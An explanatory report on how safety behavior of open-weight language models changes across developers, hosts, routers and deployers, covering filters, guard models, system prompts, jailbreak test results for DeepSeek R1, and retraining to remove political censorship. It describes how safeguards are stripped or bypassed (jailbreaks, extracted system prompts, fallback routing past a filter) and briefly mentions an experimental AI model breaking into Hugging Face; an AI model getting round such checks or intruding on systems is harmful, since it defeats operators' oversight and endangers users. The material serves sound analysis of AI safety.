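# Who is responsible for the safety behavior of an AI model served on someone else's platform

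## What decides how a hosted model behaves?

A large language model answers a question by generating one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own machines and sell access to them. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States publish at least some of their models for download. Any firm with enough hardware can then run a copy and charge people to use it.

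Copies of a model with the same name can behave differently because whoever runs one can add instructions, block some of its answers, train it further or set it up badly. When a customer gets a dangerous or strangely evasive answer, any of four companies may be responsible, and the customer usually cannot tell which.

### The parts of a served system

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they determine how likely each next token is, given the text so far. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion weights, and the programmer Simon Willison noted on its release that the download was 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight.

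An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term applies to a particular version of a model, regardless of whether the company usually publishes weights or how people buy access. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, classifies Mistral's Devstral 2 as open-weight and its Codestral 25.08 as closed, because Mistral has published weights only for the first. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data, which none of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provided.

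Training has two broad stages. A model first learns how text tends to continue. *Post-training* then shapes how it responds, using examples of good answers and rewards for the better of several attempts. One result is the *refusal*, where a model asked how to make a nerve agent writes that it cannot help. A refusal comes from the same billions of numbers as every other answer, not from a written rule inside the model.

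Whoever runs the weights also chooses the chat template and the system prompt. The model receives a conversation as one long string of text, and the *chat template* sets how that string is built, including the markers that open and close the user's turn. Post-training used one particular template, so a company that drops a marker gives the model a kind of text that was rare in its training. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, often hidden from the user. A shop might use it to tell the model to recommend only goods in stock. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), such instructions change how readily a model declines requests more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

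*Sampling settings* control how the software picks each token. The model's weights determine a score *z_i* for each candidate token *i*, and the software picks *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*z_i* / *T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Changing the temperature can therefore change how often the model refuses, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and their scores are 2 and 0. The reply opens with "Sorry" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 2, and 98% at 0.5.

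*Quantization* stores the weights in fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but less faithful to the original. Willison listed compressed versions of the Qwen model ranging from 462 gigabytes, at eight bits per number, to 94.2 gigabytes, at one bit. A *filter* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and can block them. If a customer asks how to build a bomb, the filter detects the subject and sends a stock apology, and the main model may never run.

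All of this, together with the choice of the machine that handles a given request, makes up the *served system*. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, proposed a similar unit after measuring hosted models in the last quarter of 2025. They work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they define a "service object" as

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

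where *v* is the model variant, *p* the provider, *π* the protocol through which other software calls it, *W* the length of text it accepts, *C* the price, *L* the speed, *R* the reliability and *t* the time of measurement. Time belongs in the list because a provider can change the rest from one day to the next. The definition suits a buyer who compares cost and speed. It suits a question about safety less well: Li and colleagues mention "safety wrappers" and quantization among the things that differ between providers, but give neither a symbol of its own.

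### Developer, host, router, deployer

The *developer* trains the model and publishes its weights. A *host* runs the model and sells access to it, and an *endpoint* is one address at which one host serves one model under one configuration. A host need not own any chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes a crop of start-ups that lease computing capacity from cloud firms and resell it, some of which have lately begun to buy hardware. A *router* takes a request for a named model and passes it to one of several hosts. The *deployer* is the business or person that builds the hosted model into a product or an internal process. (Statutes use some of these words differently.)

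Some deployers run open weights themselves. The research firm SlashData found in a 2026 survey that 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers complained about deployment, scaling, maintenance and the cost of machines, all of which a host takes over. Few blamed the quality of the models.

One company often fills several of these roles. DeepSeek trains models and sells access to them, so it is both developer and host; this report calls such an offering a *first-party service*. Together AI, a host, also sells post-training, which it advertises in *The Open Source AI Stack*. Hugging Face runs the site where developers publish most open weights. It also ran its own router until November 2026, when it replaced it with OpenRouter's. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) announced the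 change. OpenRouter does little besides routing. A customer's request to a language model through Hugging Face now passes through at least three companies: Hugging Face, OpenRouter and a host.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer asks the assistant in a hardware shop's app whether they can use two drain cleaners together. Some pairs give off poisonous gas when mixed.

Before the model runs, the app puts the shop's system prompt in front of the customer's question, adds product descriptions, selects a model and sets the temperature. The deployer can change all of this and knows what it has changed. The customer sees only the question and not the rest of the input, so if the system prompt forbids any remark that might discourage a sale, the customer will not see that instruction.

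The request then goes to a router. According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, its router compares hosts on effective price, throughput, the wait before a response starts, how often they turn requests away, how often requests fail, and whether they return well-formed tool calls (a tool call is a model's request that other software do something, such as look up stock). It then picks a host at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. None of these criteria measures whether a host's copy of the model refuses the requests that the developer's copy refuses. If the host fails, the router tries another, so the same question sent twice may reach two different companies.

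Two other routing details can affect safety. A host that doesn't support a setting can still receive the request and ignore the setting, unless the deployer has configured the router to use only hosts that support it. A deployer can also list backup models, which OpenRouter tries after an outage or a moderation flag, so a request that one model's filter blocked can still go to another model.

The deployer can see some of what the router does and can limit it by naming the host, forbidding substitutes and requiring a certain number format. But the router relies on the host to declare its format, and "unknown" is a permitted value. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes running a messaging assistant through the router, where roughly twenty companies served a model under a single DeepSeek name. On the day Moustafa compared them, ten of the 27 hosts on one list declared no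 format, including DeepSeek's own service.

The host applies the chat template, may add instructions and filters, and runs the model at the precision it has chosen. It can change almost anything about the answer, and only the host can see the change. The router and the shop can compare the text they receive with what other hosts return, but they cannot inspect the host's system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) states that the customer of a third-party host has no way to know whether it runs the model it names or a modified, distilled or substituted one.

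The host may filter the answer before returning it, and its software separates any tool calls from the prose. The router then passes the result to the app, which can check or rewrite it before displaying it. The customer reads a sentence about drain cleaners under the shop's logo. The model's developer takes no part in this exchange unless the router chose the developer's own service, so it otherwise can't correct the answer or find out that the question was asked.

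### What travels with the weights

When a developer serves its own model, the trained refusals are in the weights, and the other safeguards run on the developer's servers. These are filters, systems that watch accounts for patterns of misuse, and tools staff use to ban customers.

Downloading a model copies its weights, the numbers that make up the model, usually with a chat template and some recommended settings. The model's refusals are part of the weights, so they are copied too. A filter is separate software, and even if the developer publishes one for download, a host has to choose to run it. Account monitoring relies on records of who asked what, and when a host serves the model, the host, the router or the shop holds those records. The developer can't ban the shop's customer, who never had an account with it. If someone finds a phrasing that defeats the refusals, the developer can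 adjust its own service the same day, but for copies elsewhere it can only publish a new version and hope that hosts adopt it.

Some developers list the safety work they leave to deployers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents Evon v3.3, an open-weight model for Indian languages, and recommends that deployers test its safety in the target language before launch, moderate requests and answers, and restrict any tools the model can use. It also recommends logging the model version, quantization, template and sampling settings for use after an incident. That log would record much of the served system. These recommendations are only advice, and the model's permissive Apache 2.0 licence does not require deployers to follow them.

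Safety behavior carried in a model's weights is also weaker protection than it sounds, since anyone who has the weights can alter them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) states that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives", and its checklist calls for a new safety evaluation after further tuning.

Control from the developer's servers also has drawbacks. Hall recounts in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. Its staff first tried commercial American models, which declined to analyse some of the malicious code, and then used a Chinese open-weight model. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the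 whole system around a model". Ghosh was referring to the permissions and sandboxes of AI agents, but the remark also applies to hosted chat models, and when a model's weights are open, companies other than its developer build most of that system.

### How much use passes through hosts and routers

Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). By then OpenRouter was handling 250 trillion tokens a week, and the number of companies serving models through it had risen over the year from 78 to 131. In early December the most used model on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, nearly eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-ranked American model.

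Data from a second router, Vercel's AI Gateway, also support this. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* put the gateway's open-weight share at 29% in June 2026 and 36% in July, and Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported 56% for August.

Open-weight models took 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, and closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Cheap tokens go disproportionately to automated work. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests, because they re-read their own files and notes at every step. Token share is therefore a poor measure of how many people read the answers.

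These figures also don't measure the share of all open-weight use that runs through hosts, which nobody seems to know. They leave out companies that run weights on their own machines and customers who buy directly from a host, and they include requests that a router sends to a developer's first-party service. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen the largest cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, break down usage by type of model. The router figures do show that third-party hosting is a large business with many sellers. Li and colleagues also found many sellers in their sample, where 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

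### Four ways behavior changes

Between the published weights and the customer's screen, a model's behavior can change by addition, removal, retraining or accident.

*Addition* means that a company puts something around the model, such as a system prompt or a filter, without changing the weights. This can make the service stricter than the original model or just make it follow the company's instructions more closely, and the company can undo it in minutes.

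*Removal* takes a safeguard away. A host may do this simply by not rebuilding the filters that the developer runs on its own service. It may also alter the weights so that the model rarely refuses a request, and sell the altered model on that basis.

In *retraining*, the company post-trains the model further for its own purposes, such as getting a Chinese model to answer questions about Chinese politics that it used to avoid. The new behavior is then part of the weights, so it is present wherever they are served. Retraining may also unintentionally weaken refusals on unrelated subjects.

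*Accident* covers the remaining causes, such as a faulty template, a low-precision number format, or a setting that the host ignores. Moustafa sent small test images to every host of MiniMax M3, a model that can read images. Two hosts replied that there was no image but still returned the status code for success.

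## What do hosts and routers add around the model?

A company can add safeguards to a hosted model in four places without changing its weights. It can put instructions in the system prompt, check requests before the model runs, check answers before the customer reads them, or check tool calls before other software carries them out. Hosts, routers and deployers can each do some of this at their own stage, so requests to the same model may pass through several sets of checks or none.

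### Instructions in the system prompt

A safety system prompt might read "Do not give drug doses; refer the customer to a pharmacist." No separate program enforces this instruction, so how closely the model follows it depends on its post-training and on what the user writes next. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* describes well-known failures, including a car dealership's assistant that agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar and a corporate chatbot that revealed parts of its system prompt to anyone who asked politely.

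When the instruction works, the model refuses in its ordinary prose and the app's software gets a normal success code, so the refusal looks just like one that the developer trained into the weights. Whoever wrote the prompt can delete it at any time, and it may not be in the app's own code, where an auditor would look. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers store system prompts at the router as "presets", together with a choice of model and host.

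System prompts mainly make a model refuse more or less readily, as the study cited earlier found, and this has a cost. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, measures the ability to tell two kinds of case apart as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. A stern system prompt raises the first figure to 90%. If d′ stays the same, the second rises to 30%. The operator has bought 20 points of extra protection and pays for it with 20 points of extra refusals to people who asked for nothing wrong, and there are usually far more of those people.

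### Filters on requests and answers

An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, so it can block the request before the host pays to generate an answer. An output filter checks the model's answer, often together with the request. The two filters catch different things. For example, a request in code or an obscure language may get past the input filter, but the answer may still be in plain English, which the output filter can check more easily.

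The simplest filters search for fixed patterns of letters. In 1996 AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up because the town's name contains a four-letter swear word. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) uses the case as a warning to people who now have better tools. Most of those tools are *guard models*, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

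Guard models differ in which text they check. *HarmAug-Guard*, with 435 million weights, scores either a request alone or a request and its answer together. *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B* sorts requests into 29 categories of harm but, according to its model card, does not check answers or tool calls. A host that installed only HaloGuard could truthfully advertise a safety filter while leaving the model's answers unchecked.

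They also differ in who decides what counts as harmful. Developers of older guard models trained the rules into the weights, so a company that wanted different rules had to collect new examples of violations and retrain the model (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's open safety models instead read a written policy along with the text they check. A company can change the rules by editing that policy, so two hosts can run the same model and block different requests. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises operators on how to write such policies.

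Models of this kind reason in words before they give a verdict, which is slow. Ponak and colleagues put the delay at seconds per check, too long for live chat. They recommend PolicyLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights that reads the operator's policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category without writing any text. The operator then chooses the score at which to block. (Their guide comes jointly from ROOST, a charity that promotes open safety tools, and Musubi, the company that makes PolicyLM.)

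The host and the app both affect what the customer receives. When Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, blocks a request or an answer, it returns an error naming the category that triggered the filter. It can also return an "incomplete response" that gives the content filter as the reason, and Microsoft notes that harmless source code occasionally triggers this. The app's programmer sees the reason, but the person using the app sees only what the programmer chose to display, which may just be a message that something went wrong.

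### Checks on tool calls

When a model can issue refunds or delete files, its output may be dangerous without containing any harmful words. A tool-call check runs between the model and the software that would carry out the call. It needs to check whether the user's request, the name of the tool and the values the model filled in are consistent with each other.

Eisele (2026), in *LangChain4j Decision Models*, tried this kind of check with a small model running on a local machine. The test request was for a refund of 19 cents, but the proposed tool call would have refunded 1,900 cents. The checking model scored the call's agreement with the request at 0.936, above Eisele's threshold of 0.90, so the program approved a refund a hundred times too large. A check that scores similarity can miss this kind of error because a call can closely match the request and still have the wrong amount.

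If the check stops a tool call, the app has to ask the customer for confirmation or report a failure. The deployer normally controls this check because its software runs the calls. A host that serves only the model returns a tool call as text and can't tell whether anyone acted on it.

### What Azure and OpenRouter switch on

Azure runs open-weight models itself and filters them unless the customer opts out, while OpenRouter offers checks that the customer has to set up. Amazon and Google also sell filters for hosted models.

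| Protection | Azure, text models | OpenRouter's guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in requests | On, from medium severity up | Not offered |
| The same four categories in answers | On, from medium severity up | Not offered |
| Attempts to override the model's instructions | On, for requests | Optional, for requests |
| Protected text and code in answers | On | Not offered |
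| Personal data in requests | Not in the default set | Optional |
| Mismatched tool calls | Available, not in the default set | Not offered |

Azure's content filter rates hatred, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, "low" includes prejudiced opinions and offensive language, which the default setting allows, and "medium" includes depictions of people seeking and carrying out harmful instructions. None of the four categories covers fraud or computer crime. The filter therefore has no obvious ground to block a polite request for help with a phishing email, and whether the request is refused depends on the refusal behavior trained into the model's weights.

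The filter has other gaps. Microsoft states that for two of Meta's Llama models that accept images, the filter checks only the text. The filter also doesn't run when a customer calls a model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless the customer adds it separately. The second gap is easy to miss, since a programmer might change interfaces for reasons unrelated to safety.

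A customer can turn off the filter for an open-weight model when setting up the endpoint, or later in the endpoint's settings. For OpenAI's closed models on the same platform, a customer can turn the filters off only after Microsoft approves an application. Customers therefore need less permission to remove the filter from open-weight models, whose built-in safeguards anyone can also remove. This difference makes some sense, because a customer who disliked the filter on an open-weight model could take the weights to another host.

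OpenRouter's guardrails are groups of settings for spending, privacy, permitted hosts and content. OpenRouter warns that a guardrail "enforces nothing until it is assigned" to a staff member or an API key, the code that identifies an app's requests. An administrator can instead set a default for a whole workspace.

OpenRouter customers can turn on a check for jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, and for prompt injections, which are pieces of text in a document or web page disguised as instructions to the model. According to Moberg's *Guardrails* (2026), the check compares requests with more than thirty text patterns, including some for scrambled spelling and for letters separated by spaces. The customer chooses whether OpenRouter logs a match, removes the matching words or rejects the request. The check adds almost no delay, and a rejected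 request never reaches a host. But the patterns match only wording that somebody has anticipated, so they can miss a new jailbreak written in ordinary sentences.

If the customer chooses to cut words out, the model answers a different request from the one the user wrote, and the user may not know. The personal-data setting works the same way on names, card numbers and addresses. OpenRouter scans only the model's input, and if the check for names and addresses takes too long, the request goes through without that check. This keeps the service running, but a customer relying on the setting to keep patients' names from a host would probably prefer an error.

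One of the privacy settings can reduce safety. Some hosts keep requests and answers for a time solely to detect abuse, but a customer can have the router send traffic only to endpoints that retain nothing.

In October 2026 OpenRouter released Armor as a plugin, an add-on that changes a request or a response. Customers can turn a plugin on for a single request or for their whole account, and OpenRouter then runs it once per request. A setting in an individual request overrides the account default, so one line in an app's code can switch off a plugin that is on for the account, unless an administrator has selected "Prevent overrides". The app's users can't control any of these settings.

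Routing software can also vary the safeguards by request. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that examines each request's language, length, subject and wording, then applies rules to choose a model and a series of checks. A bank could require a jailbreak check on questions about accounts and omit it on questions about opening hours. Someone who tested only questions about opening hours could wrongly conclude that the service never checks for jailbreaks.

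### DeepSeek's tests with and without its filter

DeepSeek measured how much such a layer changes the behavior of its R1 reasoning model. The paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes the "risk control system" in DeepSeek's own service. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 writes an analysis and identifies any standards the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

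The company's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe, a refusal, or a safe answer that addressed the question. For a second test, the researchers combined these questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. The last column here is 100 minus the sum of the paper's first two figures.

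| Test of R1 | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with risk control | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On plain questions, the filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers. Refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points, of which 16.7 replaced unsafe answers and 5 replaced safe ones. Under jailbreaks, nearly all refusals came from the filter, since R1 alone refused almost nothing. If a host downloaded R1 and served it without a filter, an attacker could get harmful answers about six times in seven, compared with about one time in 23 on the filtered service of the same name.

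According to the paper, open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks because locally run copies lack such a system. Its figures only partly support this. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreaks, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 30.4%, and DeepSeek-V3 without the filter did so for 36.4%. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9%, which seems to be due more to R1 itself than to its weights being open.

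How researchers count refusals also affects the result. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the filter raised R1's safety score from 35.0 to 89.3, but the researchers counted every automatic refusal as safe. Many of R1's failures on HarmBench involved copyright, such as printing the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". In a separate test across 50 languages, they gave a refusal four points out of five, and the filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9%.

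The developer ran these tests on its own product, and R1 dates from January 2025. AppSOC, a company that sells security testing, found that Microsoft's filters also reduced failures. R1 on Azure failed 37.6% of AppSOC's jailbreak tests without the filters and 5% with them. AppSOC also reported that failure rates stayed very high in other critical areas even with the filters on.

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who serves R1 build a similar system, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) repeated that advice to a wider audience. DeepSeek's paper prints the review prompt in full, so a host could copy much of the design in an afternoon. The host would still need to write its own keyword list and pay for the second model.

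### How DeepSeek's service censors beyond the weights

The system that retracts instructions for making weapons can also retract political answers. The second of the eleven standards requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which for a company in China include rules on political speech. Other standards forbid answers that deny existing regulations, glorify "counter-mainstream culture" or teach people to get around network restrictions. An answer can therefore break the service's safety standards even if a user in Berlin would consider it ordinary political criticism or VPN advice.

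Because the review comes after the exchange, the system may withdraw a full answer that the model has already written. An outside host that runs only the weights has neither the keyword list nor the reviewer, so those retractions don't happen there.

Much of the censorship is also in the weights. Microsoft retrained a version of R1 to answer the censored questions, and the model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, reports a test on about 3,300 prompts in eleven languages. The original R1 gave uncensored responses to 30.7% of them. Microsoft chose subjects that R1 was known to censor, so the figure is weak evidence about political questions in general, but it shows that moving to another host removes only the original host's layer of censorship. DeepSeek's own tests don't measure how much that layer adds, because their four groups of questions cover discrimination, crime, harm to people and personal ethics,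 not political criticism.

The two uses of the filter are independent. According to the paper, others can write their own standards, so a host could keep the clause on weapons and delete the one on local policies.

### Why hosts loosen filters

Filters that do well on a test of risky questions can do badly on ordinary traffic, because most ordinary requests are harmless. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

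| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter blocks 10,890 requests, and only 900 of those blocks, about 8%, are right. In general the share of correct blocks is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *w* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. When *p* is small, *w* matters most. For half of the blocks to be right, the host would have to cut wrongful blocks from one harmless request in 100 to about one in 1,100. Catching every harmful request instead would raise the share of correct blocks only from 8% to 9%.

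People whose requests are among the 9,990 wrongly blocked complain to the deployer, the deployer complains to the host, and some of them leave. Varshney (2025), answering a customer on Microsoft's support forum, acknowledged that Azure's defaults can block legitimate requests, especially those with personal or sensitive-looking data, and explained how to adjust the thresholds. Azure charges for the check and for the model's work even when it blocks the result. The people who sent the 100 harmful requests that got through have no reason to complain, and any victims may never learn which host was involved.

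Suppose the host raises its threshold so that the filter catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of harmless ones. It now wrongly blocks 999 requests instead of 9,990, but lets through 400 harmful ones instead of 100. That is about 30 fewer wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request that gets through. This tradeoff is probably good if the harmful requests ask for insults and terrible if they ask for nerve agents, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category, as Azure allows.

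Agents increase the pressure. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests, an agent that sends 100 requests to finish one job would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because an agent may reread the same harmless file at every step, and if that file triggers the filter, the agent will hit the same block each time.

A second check can reduce wrongful blocks without letting many more harmful requests through. Suppose a keyword list flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a larger model then confirms 95% of the flagged harmful requests and wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged harmless ones. Together they block about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the blocked requests are harmful, and the larger model checks only about 51,000 of the million requests. DeepSeek's system uses this two-step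 design. Its weakness is that a harmful request containing none of the keywords never reaches the larger model.

There is also a fair argument for letting deployers decide whether to use the filter, since they know their users and the host doesn't. On a service where 5% of requests are harmful, 83% of the requests the original filter blocked would be harmful, and few people there would want it off. On a tool for hospital pharmacists, the same filter might only obstruct legitimate work. But if a host lets the pharmacists turn the filter off, it lets every customer do so, including any who chose an open-weight model for that reason.

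## What happens when a company retrains a model to remove political censorship?

DeepSeek R1's weights contain political censorship, so a host that downloads the model gets the censorship too. A company can *de-censor* the model by post-training it to answer political questions where it used to refuse or repeat a government's line. Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a de-censored R1 in February 2025, and Microsoft released another in April. Both models answer almost every question that R1 avoided, but there is much less evidence that their answers are accurate or neutral.

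### How R1 censors

To study the censorship, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected sensitive questions about China from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. It dropped any question that one of three other models flagged as unsafe and, from the rest, kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped the reasoning. It refused outright in only 2.7% of cases and gave a stock statement favourable to China in the other 97.3%, so a test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. When the researchers asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

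Naseh's team had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. When the team translated its 10,030 English questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% only because of how the team chose the questions. Direct questions seem to trigger the censorship, since R1 summarised and translated articles on sensitive subjects without any sign of it.

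Much of the suppressed information is still in the weights. The same researchers found a way to get the unmodified R1 to answer 97.9% of the questions in full. Retraining therefore mostly has to change when the model uses what it has already learned, rather than teach it Chinese history from scratch. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly rejects the idea that R1's censorship is a "detachable mask on a neutral core".

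### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces the company's account of the method. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) censors. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, a program that recognises text about those topics in several languages, and ran it over prompts from users. It kept about 40,000 prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence, that users had explicitly allowed it to train on, and that contained no information that could identify someone. Because the classifier was built from the experts' list, these prompts covered only topics the experts had thought of.

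Perplexity then needed a good answer to each prompt and, because R1 is a reasoning model, a chain of reasoning leading to that answer. The company described this as one of its biggest challenges, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, and did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from.

The sources matter because of how the training works. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes it as fine-tuning on curated pairs of questions and answers. Training of this kind normally adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

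*L* = −Σ log P(*y_t* | *x*, *y_1*, …, *y_(t−1)*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is token number *t* of the supplied answer, and P is the probability that the model gives to that token. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write the supplied answer. It falls just as much when the supplied answer is false, so errors in the training answers can become errors in the model.

Sherwood News' *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda* quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, listing three questions the company had unblocked: what China's form of government is, who Xi Jinping is, and how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. eWeek compared answers to the Nvidia question. R1 made no financial forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation against American firms through export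 bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes the model as fully "uncensored" and as a source of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The test is relevant to whether the model is uncensored, but it can't establish that its information is unbiased and accurate, since a direct, detailed answer can still be wrong.

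### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted R1 to answer more political questions and to produce less harmful material. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set with a part for each aim.

The larger part of the training data has about 350,000 examples on blocked topics. Microsoft collected keywords, turned them into questions and translated the questions into various languages. DeepSeek R1 and Microsoft's internal models then generated the answers and the reasoning. R1 could help write examples meant to remove its own censorship because it can discuss these subjects once something gets it past the stock reply.

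The remaining 110,000 of the 460,000 training examples, about 24%, come from Tulu 3, an open collection of post-training data. They belong to three sets, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which teach a model to decline harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Chinese models' refusals of sensitive questions resemble their refusals of harmful instructions. If both depend on the same mechanism, training a model to stop refusing political questions could also make it refuse fewer dangerous ones. Including safety examples in the retraining data helps counteract this effect.

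Retraining on carelessly chosen political questions makes the problem worse. Naseh's team found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the CCP. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that merely had a Chinese setting. A company that trained its model to answer everything in that collection would remove ordinary safety refusals along with the censorship.

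### How the three models compare

Most of the direct comparisons come from Microsoft, which was offering one of the three models to its customers. Hassan and colleagues report that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many of the blocked questions as R1, which means R1 answered about 45% of them.

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on blocked topics | About 45% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Microsoft |
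| Harmful output on HarmBench | At least twice MAI-DS-R1's rate | At least twice MAI-DS-R1's rate | Lowest | Microsoft |
| Maths and reasoning | Baseline | On par with R1 | Not included | Perplexity |
| General knowledge and reasoning | Baseline | Slightly below MAI-DS-R1, with a large drop on a Chinese maths test | On par with R1 | Microsoft |

The blocked-topic test used about 3,300 prompts in eleven languages. The two retrained models differed by roughly seven prompts, so they are tied on this measure. An internal Microsoft language model also graded each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it addressed the question. MAI-DS-R1 scored highest, and Hassan's team suggest that R1 1776 lost points for templated answers that were factual but sometimes off the point. The grader was instructed to assess relevance, so a confident but wrong answer could still score well if it was on topic.

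One of Microsoft's published examples is a prompt for the pros and cons of population control that doesn't mention China. R1 responded with a paragraph praising the Chinese government's population policies. Both retrained models listed arguments for and against population control.

To test for harmful output, Microsoft gave the models 320 requests from HarmBench and used a publicly available classifier to check the final answer and the visible reasoning separately. The requests cover copyright violations as well as weapons and cybercrime. In one published example, R1 and R1 1776 both printed lyrics to Billy Joel's "Piano Man", and MAI-DS-R1 declined. Refusing to print lyrics lowers the harm score without making anyone safer, although Hassan's team report that MAI-DS-R1 did better in nearly every category.

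In another example, the models were asked to name three cars that are easy to steal and explain how to steal them. R1 and R1 1776 named cars and described thieves' methods. MAI-DS-R1 first declined to give instructions, then named much the same cars and mentioned some of the same tools. It gave less detail than the others, but its opening refusal makes the difference look larger than it was. R1 1776 behaved much like R1, as one would expect from retraining aimed only at political subjects.

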